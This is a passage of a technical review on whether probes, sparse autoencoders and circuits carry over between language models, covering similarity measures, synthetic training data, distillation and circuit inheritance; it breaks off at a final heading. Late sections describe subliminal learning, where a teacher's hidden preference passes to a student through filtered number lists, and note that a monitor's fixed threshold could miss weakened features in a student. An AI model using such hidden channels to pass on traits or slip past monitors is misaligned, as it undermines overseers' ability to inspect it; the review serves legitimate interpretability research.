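$$w \cdot h_{\text{old}} + b \;\approx\; (M^\top w) \cdot h_{\text{new}} + (w \cdot c + b).$$

The researcher can estimate $M$ by running both models on the same texts, without labelling any of them.

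A high CKA score suggests that such a map exists for many properties, but not necessarily for the one the researcher needs. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show why. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' centred activations, and let $z$ be a list of target values for a probe, one for each text. If training penalises large probe weights, the best probes' outputs are proportional to $XX^\top z$ and $YY^\top z$. Averaging the agreement between these outputs over random choices of $z$ gives

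$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[z^\top XX^\top YY^\top z\right] = \lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2,$$

which is linear CKA before rescaling. So CKA measures how well probes agree on average over random targets, and directions with high variance dominate that average.

Suppose two models represent subject matter identically, with a variance of 100, and represent good wishes in unrelated ways, with a variance of 1. Their CKA is $10{,}000/10{,}001 \approx 0.9999$, but a good-wishes probe would not transfer. Canonical correlation analysis, which weights every direction equally, would give the same pair a score of 0.5. Whichever score is used, the particular probe still has to be tested on labelled texts.

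*Shared distances* would allow the most transfer. As in Huh and colleagues' idealised case, a researcher could rotate and shift a whole SAE dictionary into the new model without changing its angles or feature strengths. A rotation doesn't amplify noise, whereas a general linear map may have to stretch small differences and amplify the noise in them. This is especially harmful to a dictionary because it has to reconstruct the entire representation. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the best probes' outputs, but the reverse doesn't always hold. However, agreement on distances has the weakest support in the vision-language studies. Shi and colleagues found that stretching or compressing one model's distance scale barely reduced the mismatch, so a simple conversion is unlikely to fix it.

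Even a perfect match in distances would not show that two models share a circuit. Suppose two models take a list of numbers and represent whether their sum is even. One adds the numbers and checks the last digit, while the other counts the odd numbers. Their activations for the answer could be identical even though they computed it differently. Similarity scores compare only activations, not the weights that produce them or the later components that use them. Landau and Keren similarly argue that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis would need to examine how a model uses its representations in particular tasks.

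A low similarity score doesn't rule out a shared circuit either. Maheswaranathan and others, cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that recurrent networks with different architectures solved a task with similar algorithms but arranged their representations differently. To find out whether two models share a circuit, a researcher has to intervene in both, for example by disabling the component that adds the numbers and checking whether the answer changes.

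## Do models agree because of a shared world or shared data?

Language models that agree on fine-grained neighbourhoods have usually learned from much of the same text. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu et al., 2025) notes that GPT-3, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi all learned from parts of Common Crawl, and that the first three also learned from Wikipedia and collections of books. Agreement between such models could come from a shared world or from shared data, and comparing more web-trained models won't show which.

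An experiment could separate the explanations by independently varying the facts (the *world*), who writes about them and in which words (the *corpus*), and what the text requires a model to predict (the *task*). For example, two authors could each describe two maps of the same towns, one correct and one with the towns shuffled. Each author would write about each map once as travel directions and once as quiz questions, which gives eight training sets. If a shared world causes agreement, models trained on text about the correct map should resemble each other regardless of who wrote it. If a shared source causes it, the models should group by author. The eight networks would also need different random starting weights, because networks with the same starting weights may stay similar for that reason alone. Existing studies vary only one or two of these things, and several don't control the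 starting weights.

### Seven kinds of question about one map

The closest existing experiment also uses a map. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) took the coordinates of 5,075 real cities as the world. A program used them to answer seven kinds of question: the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to another, the angle that three cities form, the area of a triangle, the perimeter of a polygon, whether a city lies inside a polygon, and whether two line segments cross. Park trained small transformers on lines such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, where the city numbers are random. The models never received a coordinate, so any map inside them had to come from the answers.

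Models trained on a single kind of question arranged the cities differently. Distance questions produced thread-like shapes, angle questions a flat sheet, and compass questions separate clusters. CKA between models trained on different tasks fell as low as 0.48, but a linear probe could recover the coordinates from nearly all of them. The exception was the model for crossing segments, which failed to learn its task alone but succeeded when Park added any other task. A researcher could therefore train a new coordinate probe on almost any of these models, but findings about how one model arranges the cities would not carry over to another.

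Two kinds of question were enough to remove most of the difference. Every pair of two-task models had a CKA above 0.84, and models with no task in common levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers, where a third task added little. Every model was trained on 42 million lines, and the single-task models were accurate too, so neither extra training nor better performance explains the change. Chance doesn't explain it either, since by Shi and colleagues' formula it would give a CKA of at most about 0.06 for roughly 4,500 cities with 256 numbers each. This is good controlled evidence for the many-tasks argument, and it shows that models can agree closely without sharing any training examples.

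The models' agreement is weaker evidence for a shared world, because the program that generated the data stored the cities' true positions. The models may have converged on the real positions or on the stored ones, and for real cities these are the same. One of Park's side experiments partly separates the two by adding 100 invented "Atlantis" cities, placed in the middle of the Atlantic, to one model's training data from the start. A probe located them as accurately as real cities, so the model had learned the program's positions, even where they didn't match the Earth. Student models would probably converge on a teacher model's consistent errors about positions in the same way.

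These results suggest that a model trained on a narrow synthetic corpus, with only one kind of exercise, might arrange its concepts quite differently from a web-trained model, even if every exercise is accurate. If so, adding a different kind of exercise about the same things might help transfer more than adding many more of the original kind. NVIDIA's five rephrasing prompts may not count as five tasks in this sense, since they mostly change the wording, while Park's tasks require different calculations. The results also may not carry over to large language models, since Park's models had six layers and all used the same architecture and city names.

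Even a model that has learned all seven tasks can fail to add new facts to its map. Park fine-tuned one on 100,000 lines about Atlantis, mixed with some of the old data to prevent forgetting. After training on angle questions, the model could also use the new cities in other kinds of question, but after training on distance questions, it could use them only for distances. Combining distance questions with another kind often gave worse results than training on the better of the two alone. When the fine-tuning included distance questions, a probe trained on the old cities located the Atlantis cities with errors nearly ten times as large as when it didn't. Park calls distance a *divergent* task because the models trained on it alone were least like the others, but the experiments don't show why it has this effect. A model with about four times as many parameters had the same problem.

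A developer might see something similar when teaching an existing model about recent events with synthetic text in a single format. The model could answer questions in that format correctly, while an old probe stayed accurate on what the model had learned before but failed on everything new.

### Shared documents and shared tasks

Li and colleagues trained pairs of small networks and varied how much the two had in common. In some pairs, both networks learned from the same kind of data, and the share of identical examples ranged from none to all. In others, the networks shared different numbers of categories, such as classes of photograph or collections of text in different styles. Sharing a category also means sharing its examples, so Li and colleagues added a test in which both networks trained on the same images, each showing a shape and a digit, but with different labels. The table gives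 the endpoints of the lines they fitted to their results.

| What varied | Networks | Test inputs | CKA with no overlap | CKA with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical photographs | image classifiers | new photographs of the same kind | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Identical passages of Shakespeare | language models | Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Whole collections of text | language models | collections new to both | 0.58 | 1.00 |
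| Labels for the same images | image classifiers | images of the same kind | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Even language models trained on entirely different passages of Shakespeare scored 0.80, so sharing the same documents mattered much less than sharing the same kind of documents. This makes the confound harder to remove, because two web corpora would not be independent sources even after every duplicate document was deleted. It is also somewhat encouraging for synthetic data. If the pattern holds for large models, a student trained without any human-written documents could still resemble a web-trained model, as long as its corpus contains the same kinds of text. But Shakespeare and computer code differ in both authors and subjects, so either difference could have caused the drop to 0.58 for models trained on different collections.

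Two networks trained on the same images had almost nothing in common when one learned to name the shapes and the other the digits. Similarity rose as the two sets of labels became more alike, but the labels also became more detailed, going from 8 or 10 classes to 800. Some of the rise may therefore come from having to represent more about each image rather than from sharing a task.

Li and colleagues compared the causes by using mutual information to measure how well the amount of overlap predicts the CKA score. The mutual information was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared labels, and 0.747 when categories and examples overlapped together. These figures support the idea that both causes matter, but they rank the causes only loosely, because they come from different networks and datasets and because something can predict similarity well while changing it very little.

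Classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, were an exception. Their CKA fell from 0.76 to 0.65 as the networks shared more classes, although it rose on unrelated images such as handwritten digits. Li and colleagues think CKA fell because features were more widely spread in the networks that shared more classes.

### Real, rendered and generated images

*Task2Sim* (Mishra, Panda and colleagues, 2021) compared vision networks of the same design, some trained on 100,000 ImageNet photographs and others on 100,000 synthetic images from a graphics engine. Their early layers were largely similar, but their later layers differed. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the early layers represent edges, curves and textures, which both kinds of image contain.

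The graphics engine's settings also affected agreement. One set of images varied everything at random, including the material of each part of an object. For another set, a trained system selected which properties to vary in order to improve the network's performance on later tasks. The network trained on this second set resembled the ImageNet network more closely, so more variety did not mean more agreement. Random materials may have reduced agreement by removing real associations, such as the one between tables and wood. A generator might similarly remove the association between exams and good-luck wishes.

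*Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in YOLOv3, a network that finds cars and people in street scenes. One version was trained on real driving photographs and the other on scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The CKA between the two versions was above 0.9 in the first 13 layers, but between 0.05 and 0.2 in the layers that output the detections.

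But all of these networks started with the same 75 layers, pretrained on ImageNet photographs. In one of the two game-trained networks, these layers stayed frozen, so only the detection part learned from synthetic images. In the other, every layer could change, yet on average it was about as similar to the network trained on real photographs as the frozen one was. Ljungqvist and colleagues conclude that the shared starting layers remained dominant after further training. When they compared networks with different random seeds, the early layers' similarity scores were no longer close to 1. The study is therefore poor evidence that real and synthetic images independently lead to the same early layers.

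Agreement in the first layers would be weak evidence even without a shared start. Ljungqvist and colleagues describe earlier work in which the first layers of two untrained networks had a CKA near 1, and those of a trained and an untrained network had a CKA of about 0.8. First layers change their input so little that two of them can look alike even before training.

Generated images can also change the early layers. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on small real photographs or on images of the same ten classes from one of two generators. The networks trained on Stable Diffusion images diverged from the one trained on real photographs in the very first layers. With images from the better generator, the first few layers matched and the later ones diverged, but in the middle of the network the divergence was about half as large as with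 Stable Diffusion. The Stable Diffusion images also had different patterns of brightness, which may explain the early divergence. Because the networks diverged despite having the same starting weights, this result is more informative than the agreement in the object detectors.

Mixing in 30–40% real photographs restored classification to about the level reached with real photographs alone, but that test measured performance, not representations. In text, the equivalent of odd brightness might be odd punctuation or word frequencies. If so, training on text from a generator with strong stylistic patterns could change even a language model's early layers.

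### Circuits that form without meaning

Evidence for shared circuits comes from a quite different kind of synthetic data, the artificial sequences used in *pre-pretraining*. Researchers train a language model briefly on these sequences before training it on text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used formal languages, whose strings follow exact rules but have no meaning. After this step, a model with a billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same loss. The attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that had formed on the formal language remained crucial to the model's performance on grammar tests.

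Other studies also found reusable parts. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that the largest benefits were often in the attention layers, and that attention layers from one model could work with other layers from another. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also tests attention layers and the other layers separately, by keeping one kind and resetting the other to random values. Which kind is more useful seems to depend on the artificial data. *Logic Before Language* (2026) first trains a model on logical derivations, then discards everything tied to the logical symbols before training on text, so whatever helps the model afterwards must be in the body of the network rather than its vocabulary.

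Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, traced most of one such benefit to a specific circuit. In a first stage, they trained models with 127 million parameters on different kinds of sequence. They then replaced the tokenizer, token embeddings and output layer, and trained the models on English. The table shows how much the best first stage for each kind of sequence reduced perplexity after 10 million words of English, compared with no first stage.

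| First stage | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|
| English | 45% |
| Turkish | 37% |
| German | 35% |
| Part-of-speech tags, such as "noun" or "verb", in place of English words | 20% |
| Shuffle-Dyck, a language of brackets that must all close but may cross | 11% |

Most of the benefit of the English first stage came from an *induction circuit*, the kind that completed "Ms Okafor" in the earlier example. Training on English or part-of-speech tags produced this circuit, but training on brackets did not. Fittschen and colleagues copied the circuit and the whole first layer into a model with random weights. After 30 million words, this model had 79% of the benefit of the full English first stage. Copying the same first layer with six random heads gave only 37%. They then built the circuit by hand, using measurements of the trained circuit but none of its weights, and the hand-built version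 gave 102%.

These results support shared low-level circuits much more than shared concepts. An induction circuit matches identical tokens, whatever they mean. It can form when a model trains on part-of-speech tags instead of words, and it still works after researchers replace the whole vocabulary. The hand-built version contained no knowledge of English and helped just as much. It is therefore reasonable to expect induction circuits in a successor trained on synthetic text, as long as that text contains repeated sequences, but finding one would not show that the successor has the same concept of a good wish.

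The researcher would probably have to look for the circuit again, though. When Fittschen and colleagues trained one randomly initialised network body three times, changing the embeddings, tokenizer and order of the data, no induction head appeared in the same place in all three runs. When they trained the body on English first, the heads stayed in nearly the same places because later training reused them.

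The benefit of a first stage also fades. After 300 million words of English, the advantage of the English first stage was under 1%, and Shuffle-Dyck's was about 3%. Fittschen and colleagues cite Riazhskykh and others, who found that gains vary with model size, tokenizer and language, and Stern and others, who found that gains can depend on the random starting weights. These findings make a first stage less useful for saving compute, but they don't count against shared circuits. Much of the English advantage disappeared because the models without a first stage formed their own induction circuits after about 15 to 30 million words. That is convergence in the strict sense, since these models did not inherit the circuit.

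### Models of molecules and materials

If a shared world makes models agree in any field, it should in physics and chemistry, where the laws don't depend on who describes them. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. They compared 59 models, many more than the seven in the Imperial College comparison. Some take the positions of atoms in space as input, some take proteins or molecules written as strings of characters, and others are general language models.

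Models with different kinds of input agreed significantly on small molecules, more than vision and language models typically do. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones were more similar to the best one. Language models given molecules as strings agreed with the atomic models about as well as specialised string models did. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts this pattern.

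On materials like those in the training data, models trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same architecture. For example, eSEN and EquiformerV2, two different designs, agreed more closely when both were trained on the OMat24 dataset than two eSEN models did when trained on different datasets. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current materials models are limited by their data and don't yet have a truly universal representation of matter.

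Many of the models also share training data. According to the paper's list, 30 of the 34 models that take atomic positions learned from at least one of three public datasets. These datasets contain results from simulations that approximate quantum mechanics, so they are themselves a kind of synthetic data, though based on physics. If the simulations share an error, the models may agree on the error as well as on the physics. MACE-OFF, which learned from a different dataset with a different level of approximation, predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations were not much like those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a sign that MACE-OFF learned a narrow solution, since it did worse than the best-aligned models on a broader test. That may be right, but we would also expect MACE-OFF to differ if shared data caused part of the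 agreement among the others.

Models can even agree because they all fail to represent the same information. On large molecules unlike the materials most of these models were trained on, nearly all of them performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. The representations had all lost the details that distinguish such molecules, and they grouped by architecture instead of by dataset. An interpretability researcher could be misled in the same way when comparing a web-trained model with a student model trained on synthetic data, if the text is unfamiliar to both. A high similarity score might mean only that neither model represents much about the text, so the researcher would also need to check, for instance with probes, that both models represent the distinctions of interest.

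## Does a student trained on a teacher's outputs inherit its internal workings?

If students inherited a teacher's internal workings, researchers could reuse the teacher's feature labels on them. But training rewards a student only for matching the teacher's outputs, so its internal workings may still differ. How much they can differ depends partly on the training data. Synthetic text provides only *hard labels*, the tokens the teacher wrote. *Soft labels* give the probability the teacher assigned to every possible token. They carry more information about the teacher, so students trained on them should be more likely to inherit its internal workings.

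### When the outputs are identical

A language model's last step has a standard form. Let $f(x)$ be the final representation of a text $x$, a list of $M$ numbers, and let each token $y$ have its own vector $g(y)$ of the same length. The model's next-token probabilities are

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

According to a theorem in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), if two models of this form give identical probabilities for every text and token, an invertible linear map turns one model's final representations into the other's. The proof is short. Pick a reference token $y_0$ and write $g_0(y) = g(y) - g(y_0)$. The denominator cancels when one token's probability is divided by another's, so

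$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot g_0(y) = f'(x) \cdot g_0'(y),$$

where the primes mark the second model. Now choose $M$ tokens and make their vectors $g_0(y)$ the columns of a matrix $L$, and likewise $L'$ for the second model. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and therefore

$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = L^{-\top} L'^\top.$$

The last step works only if $L$ is invertible. The *diversity condition* ensures this by requiring $M$ tokens whose vectors $g_0(y)$ point in independent directions. It requires the same of the text representations, which makes $A$ invertible too. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, so it should satisfy the condition easily.

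*All or None* (2024) gives an example where the condition fails. Three tokens have the vectors $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The first coordinate of $f(x)$ adds the same amount to every token's score, so it cancels out of the probabilities. Two models could store completely different information in that coordinate and still make the same predictions.

Researchers can use the theorem's map $A$ to translate final-layer probes from one model to the other, even if the models have different architectures and numbers of layers. But because the theorem allows these differences, it leaves open how each model arrives at its final representation. It doesn't cover earlier layers or circuits, and many probes and SAEs use activations from the middle of the network.

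### When the outputs are only close

No real student matches its teacher exactly. Researchers usually measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the part of the training loss that a student can reduce. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to connecting their final representations.

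Their construction rearranges clusters of representations. Here is a small version with invented words and numbers. Suppose a model has two dimensions and has to complete "Good ..." with one of four words, whose vectors point in these directions:

| Word | Direction in the teacher | Direction in the student |
|---|---|---|
| luck | north | north |
| morning | east | south |
| grief | south | east |
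| riddance | west | west |

Every word vector has length 10, and every text's representation has length 1 and points toward the correct word. When the correct word is "luck", it scores 10, the words at right angles to it score 0, and the opposite word scores −10. Both models therefore give "luck" a probability of about 0.9999 and differ only on very unlikely words. The teacher gives "morning" a chance of 1 in 22,000 and "grief" about 1 in 500 million, and the student reverses these two probabilities. The KL divergence is about 0.0007 bits. Doubling the length of the word vectors would reduce it to less than a ten-millionth of a bit without changing any text's representation.

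Suppose a researcher has a linear probe for pleasant phrases. In the teacher, a straight line separates "luck" and "morning" from "grief" and "riddance", so the probe works perfectly. In the student, the two pleasant words lie opposite each other, and so do the two unpleasant ones. No straight line separates the two pairs, so even a new linear probe trained on the student would fail.

When Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair and lengthened the token vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map connects two sets of representations, stayed near 0.001 throughout.

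They saw something similar in networks they trained to classify small photographs. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, while another placed them between cars and horses. The two had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. However, their predictions were not close (the KL divergence was about 1.1), and each network's final representation had only two dimensions. The example therefore shows that equally good models can differ, which is less surprising than the theorem.

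To guarantee that models with similar outputs have similar representations, Nielsen and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a stricter distance based on log probabilities, which treats the difference between 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 500 million as large. The distance rescales the log probabilities by how much they normally vary, then takes the largest mismatch over the tokens and texts compared. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity of the final representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is their number of dimensions. A dissimilarity of 0 means that the representations are identical up to a linear map. A bound above 1 is uninformative, so for a model with 768 dimensions $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.00065. The photograph classifiers were much too far apart for the bound to apply.

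On an artificial task with points in a plane, networks with 256 units per layer were closer to one another by the stricter distance than networks with 16, and their representations were more similar. This fits Huh and colleagues' argument that greater capacity helps models converge, though the representations were again two-dimensional.

A follow-up paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, tested what this means for distillation. It uses the average squared difference between the two models' *logits*, the scores before the model converts them to probabilities. A small logit distance guarantees similar final representations. The KL divergence limits the logit distance only if both models give every token at least some minimum probability $\tau$:

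$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\ln \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. The KL divergence therefore guarantees nothing unless the student matches its teacher almost perfectly.

The experiment used pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 marked attributes, such as the colour of its crest. A linear classifier could read the attribute from the teacher's final representation 92% of the time. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence named the bird correctly 93% of the time, slightly more often than the teacher. But a linear classifier could read the attribute from these students only 6% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, it could read the attribute 72% to 75% of the time.

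This failure is probably less likely in language models, because their vocabulary includes words for features such as crests and colours, and some texts use those words, whereas a bird classifier outputs only the names of birds. Nielsen and colleagues had not yet tried the experiment on language models. Matching logits, the remedy for this failure, is not possible when a student learns only from text, because the text doesn't include the teacher's scores for words the teacher didn't write.

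### What happened to circuits in distilled models

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a student with 6 layers instead of 12 and 82 million parameters instead of 124 million. They gave both models sequences such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", continued until just before the next number. They scored each model by how strongly it preferred the correct number to the last one it had seen.

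To find each model's circuit, the researchers disabled attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the other main components of each layer) one at a time, replacing each component's activations with their average over prompts with scrambled numbers. They kept a component in the circuit if disabling it lowered the score by at least 20%, then tested the connections between components in the same way. The resulting circuits were fairly complete. Each model lost about a fifth of its score when the researchers kept only the circuit, and ranked the wrong number above the right one when they disabled only the circuit.

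| Role of the head | In the teacher | In the student | Teacher's loss if disabled | Student's loss if disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing repeated items | layer 1, head 5 | none found | 28% | – |
| Detecting the numbers | layer 4, head 4 | layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Moving them to the end of the text | layer 7, head 11 | layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Attending to the last number, to find its successor | layer 9, head 1 | layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

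The student seems to have merged the teacher's layer 9 and layer 10 MLPs into its own layer 4 MLP. It also lacked an MLP that had pushed the teacher toward repeating the last number, so losing a component was sometimes an improvement.

In every matched pair, disabling the head hurt the student much more than the teacher. The same pattern appeared in two other pairs of models, BERT with DistilBERT and Llama-3.1-8B with a 4-billion-parameter student. Across all three pairs, disabling a component lowered the student's score, on average, about two and a half to four times as much as the teacher's. But the students were all smaller than their teachers. A network with half the layers has fewer components that can compensate for a disabled one, whatever it learns from, and the study didn't include a small model trained without a teacher for comparison. So these results don't show that distillation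 itself makes a model more fragile.

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) found that DistilGPT2 had entirely lost a different GPT-2 circuit, which picks the right name to complete sentences such as "Ana and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a book to". GPT-2 preferred the right name 95% of the time and DistilGPT2 only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The teacher has heads that copy the right name, but none of the student's heads did this. The student kept most of the teacher's ability on another task, which requires a year later than the one in the prompt (87% accuracy, against the teacher's 94%). Its head 1 in layer 4 had almost the same attention pattern as the teacher's head 1 in layer 9, the same pair that Haskins and Adams had matched.

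Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as active remapping of the circuit into a shallower network, but a simpler explanation is that DistilGPT2 began with copies of every other layer of GPT-2. In all three pairs in the table, the teacher's head and the student's have the same number within their layers, as one would expect if the student had kept the heads it was given. The lost head may have been in a layer that wasn't copied. However, some of the teacher's name-copying heads are also in layer 9, so the student probably started with them and stopped using them to copy names.

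The name task also shows that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee shared circuits. The two models' average CKA at comparable depths was 0.92, even though one lacked a whole circuit. GPT-2's SAEs partly worked on the student. In the middle and at the end of the network, the correlation between a feature's strength in the two models was about 0.53. The student's features were also only about half as strong, so a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold could miss them.

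DistilGPT2 is a favorable case for inheritance because it was trained on GPT-2's soft labels and started with some of its weights. A student that starts from random weights and trains only on its teacher's text has neither advantage. DistilGPT2 also differs from such a student because it was trained on web pages rather than text GPT-2 had written.

### Training a student to copy a circuit

A developer who wants the student to share a particular circuit can train for it directly. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) does this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and students of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The two tasks were tracking which box contained which object and working out where a character in a story believed an object to be.

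They first paired heads by importance, matching each head in the student's circuit with a teacher head whose removal had a similar effect on performance. They then added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{pairs}} \big(1 - \mathrm{CKA}(\text{student head}, \text{teacher head})\big).$$

The table shows the larger student's accuracy.

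| Training | Boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 58% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 78% | 63% |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 77% | 62% |
| Same, with matched heads aligned | 82% | 65% |
| Same, with heads paired at random | 63% | 49% |

For synthetic data, the comparison with training on the teacher's answers alone is more relevant than the gain in accuracy. In the smaller student, the average CKA between matched heads on the box task was 0.37 before training, 0.41 after training on answers alone, and 0.71 after training with the alignment penalty. The last figure is high partly because training optimized CKA directly, so Wadhwa and colleagues also measured how much each head affected the answer. The correlation between the effects of matched student and teacher heads rose from 0.18 to 0.27 with answers alone and to 0.55 with the alignment penalty.

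The student got better at the task by imitating its teacher's answers, but its circuit became only slightly more like the teacher's. The training was short and covered one narrow task, and the student already had its own way of doing that task. Pretraining on trillions of tokens from a teacher might have a larger effect. Circuit distillation also requires access to the teacher's activations and an already identified circuit, so it can't help when only the teacher's text is available.

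### Why good behaviour may hide a different structure

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives one reason to expect such mismatches to be common. It distinguishes a representation that is adequate for a task from an ideal one, and proposes that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured when the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and entangled when pieces that should be independent interfere with one another. For instance, a network might have separate machinery for wishing people a quick recovery and for wishing them a safe journey, and the safe-journey machinery might also affect how formal an email sounds.

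A teacher and a student could divide the concept of good wishes differently and still write the same letters. A researcher would notice the difference only by intervening, perhaps by strengthening a "good wishes" direction and finding that it changes letters to patients but not letters to travellers. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can match on everything we observe and still differ under intervention.

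The hypothesis is a reason to test students by intervention, but it isn't evidence that any particular language model is fractured, because it came from observations in neuroevolution and artificial life. It does fit Ognev and colleagues' finding that features with the same label in two models can promote rather different words.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

So far, the student has inherited less than its behaviour suggests, but in *subliminal learning* it picks up traits that a reader would not expect from its training data. Cloud and others gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the preference and trained a student on the rest. The student then named owls more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

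Their explanation relied on the student and teacher having the same initial weights $\theta$. Suppose a small change $\Delta$ to these weights makes the teacher love owls. The change also shifts its outputs on number prompts by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how those outputs respond to each weight. A student that starts at $\theta$ and takes one gradient step to reduce its squared error on the teacher's outputs changes its weights by $\delta = \eta J^\top J \Delta$, with $\eta$ the step size. Therefore

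$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

If the teacher's numbers changed at all, the student moves partly in the direction that gave the teacher its preference for owls, even though the student was trained only on numbers. A student with different initial weights has a different $J$, and $\Delta$ has no special meaning for it. Cloud and others also did not find transfer between independently initialised models, which suggested that transfer requires shared initial weights.

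In later experiments, Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, gave some teachers a preference for an animal through a written instruction and others by adding a steering vector to their activations at one layer. Students of the steered teachers developed a change in their activations that closely resembled the steering vector and peaked at the same layer. Students of the instructed teachers came to prefer the animal about as strongly or more so, but showed no such peak.

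The results from the steered teachers are direct evidence that a student can inherit an internal direction through hard labels. The results from the instructed teachers show that a student can also acquire a preference without that direction. Hadley and Gultepe think the signal depends on accidental connections in the weights rather than on meaning. When they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

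The trait a student acquires can also be less precise than the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher that favored emerald raised a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of their comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A researcher who used the teacher's label for the student's new preference would often be slightly wrong. All the teacher-student pairs in the study started from the same checkpoint.

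*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) showed that subliminal learning does not require shared initial weights. The experiments used small Pythia and OLMo models that differed in initial weights, in the order or source of their training data, in size, or in architecture. Students learned from numbers generated by a biased teacher, and control students learned from numbers generated by an unbiased model. The paper reports results for many combinations of training settings.

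| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise among those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
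| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The last column gives the median rise in the probability of the teacher's animal, but only for students that ended above the highest control. Including the other runs would lower the medians. For Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order, about four runs in five failed to beat the highest control, and the successful ones typically gained less than a percentage point. The effect is still real, since 5,010 of these runs beat every control and chance would rarely produce more than 586. Gains were occasionally large, with a maximum of 61 points.

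The importance of shared initial weights also differed between the two families. In Pythia, sharing initial weights helped much more than sharing the order of the data, while in OLMo, sharing a corpus helped slightly more than sharing initial weights. The original account therefore explains why transfer within one model is so strong, but something else must explain the weaker transfer between models.

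Part of that signal may simply be how often certain numbers appear. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at random, keeping only how often each number had come first in the teacher's lists. When teacher and student came from the same model, these random lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. If models trained on human text share weak associations between certain numbers and animals, a shift in number frequencies could carry a preference from one model to another. That would be a small case of shared representations, though the study measured preferences and did not look for the features behind them.

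With soft labels, preferences passed between different models much more readily, in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, a teacher from a different model had more effect than one from the student's own base model. But soft labels include the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even when no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from the loss, transfer dropped sharply, and there was almost none from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one.

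### Which findings a researcher could reuse

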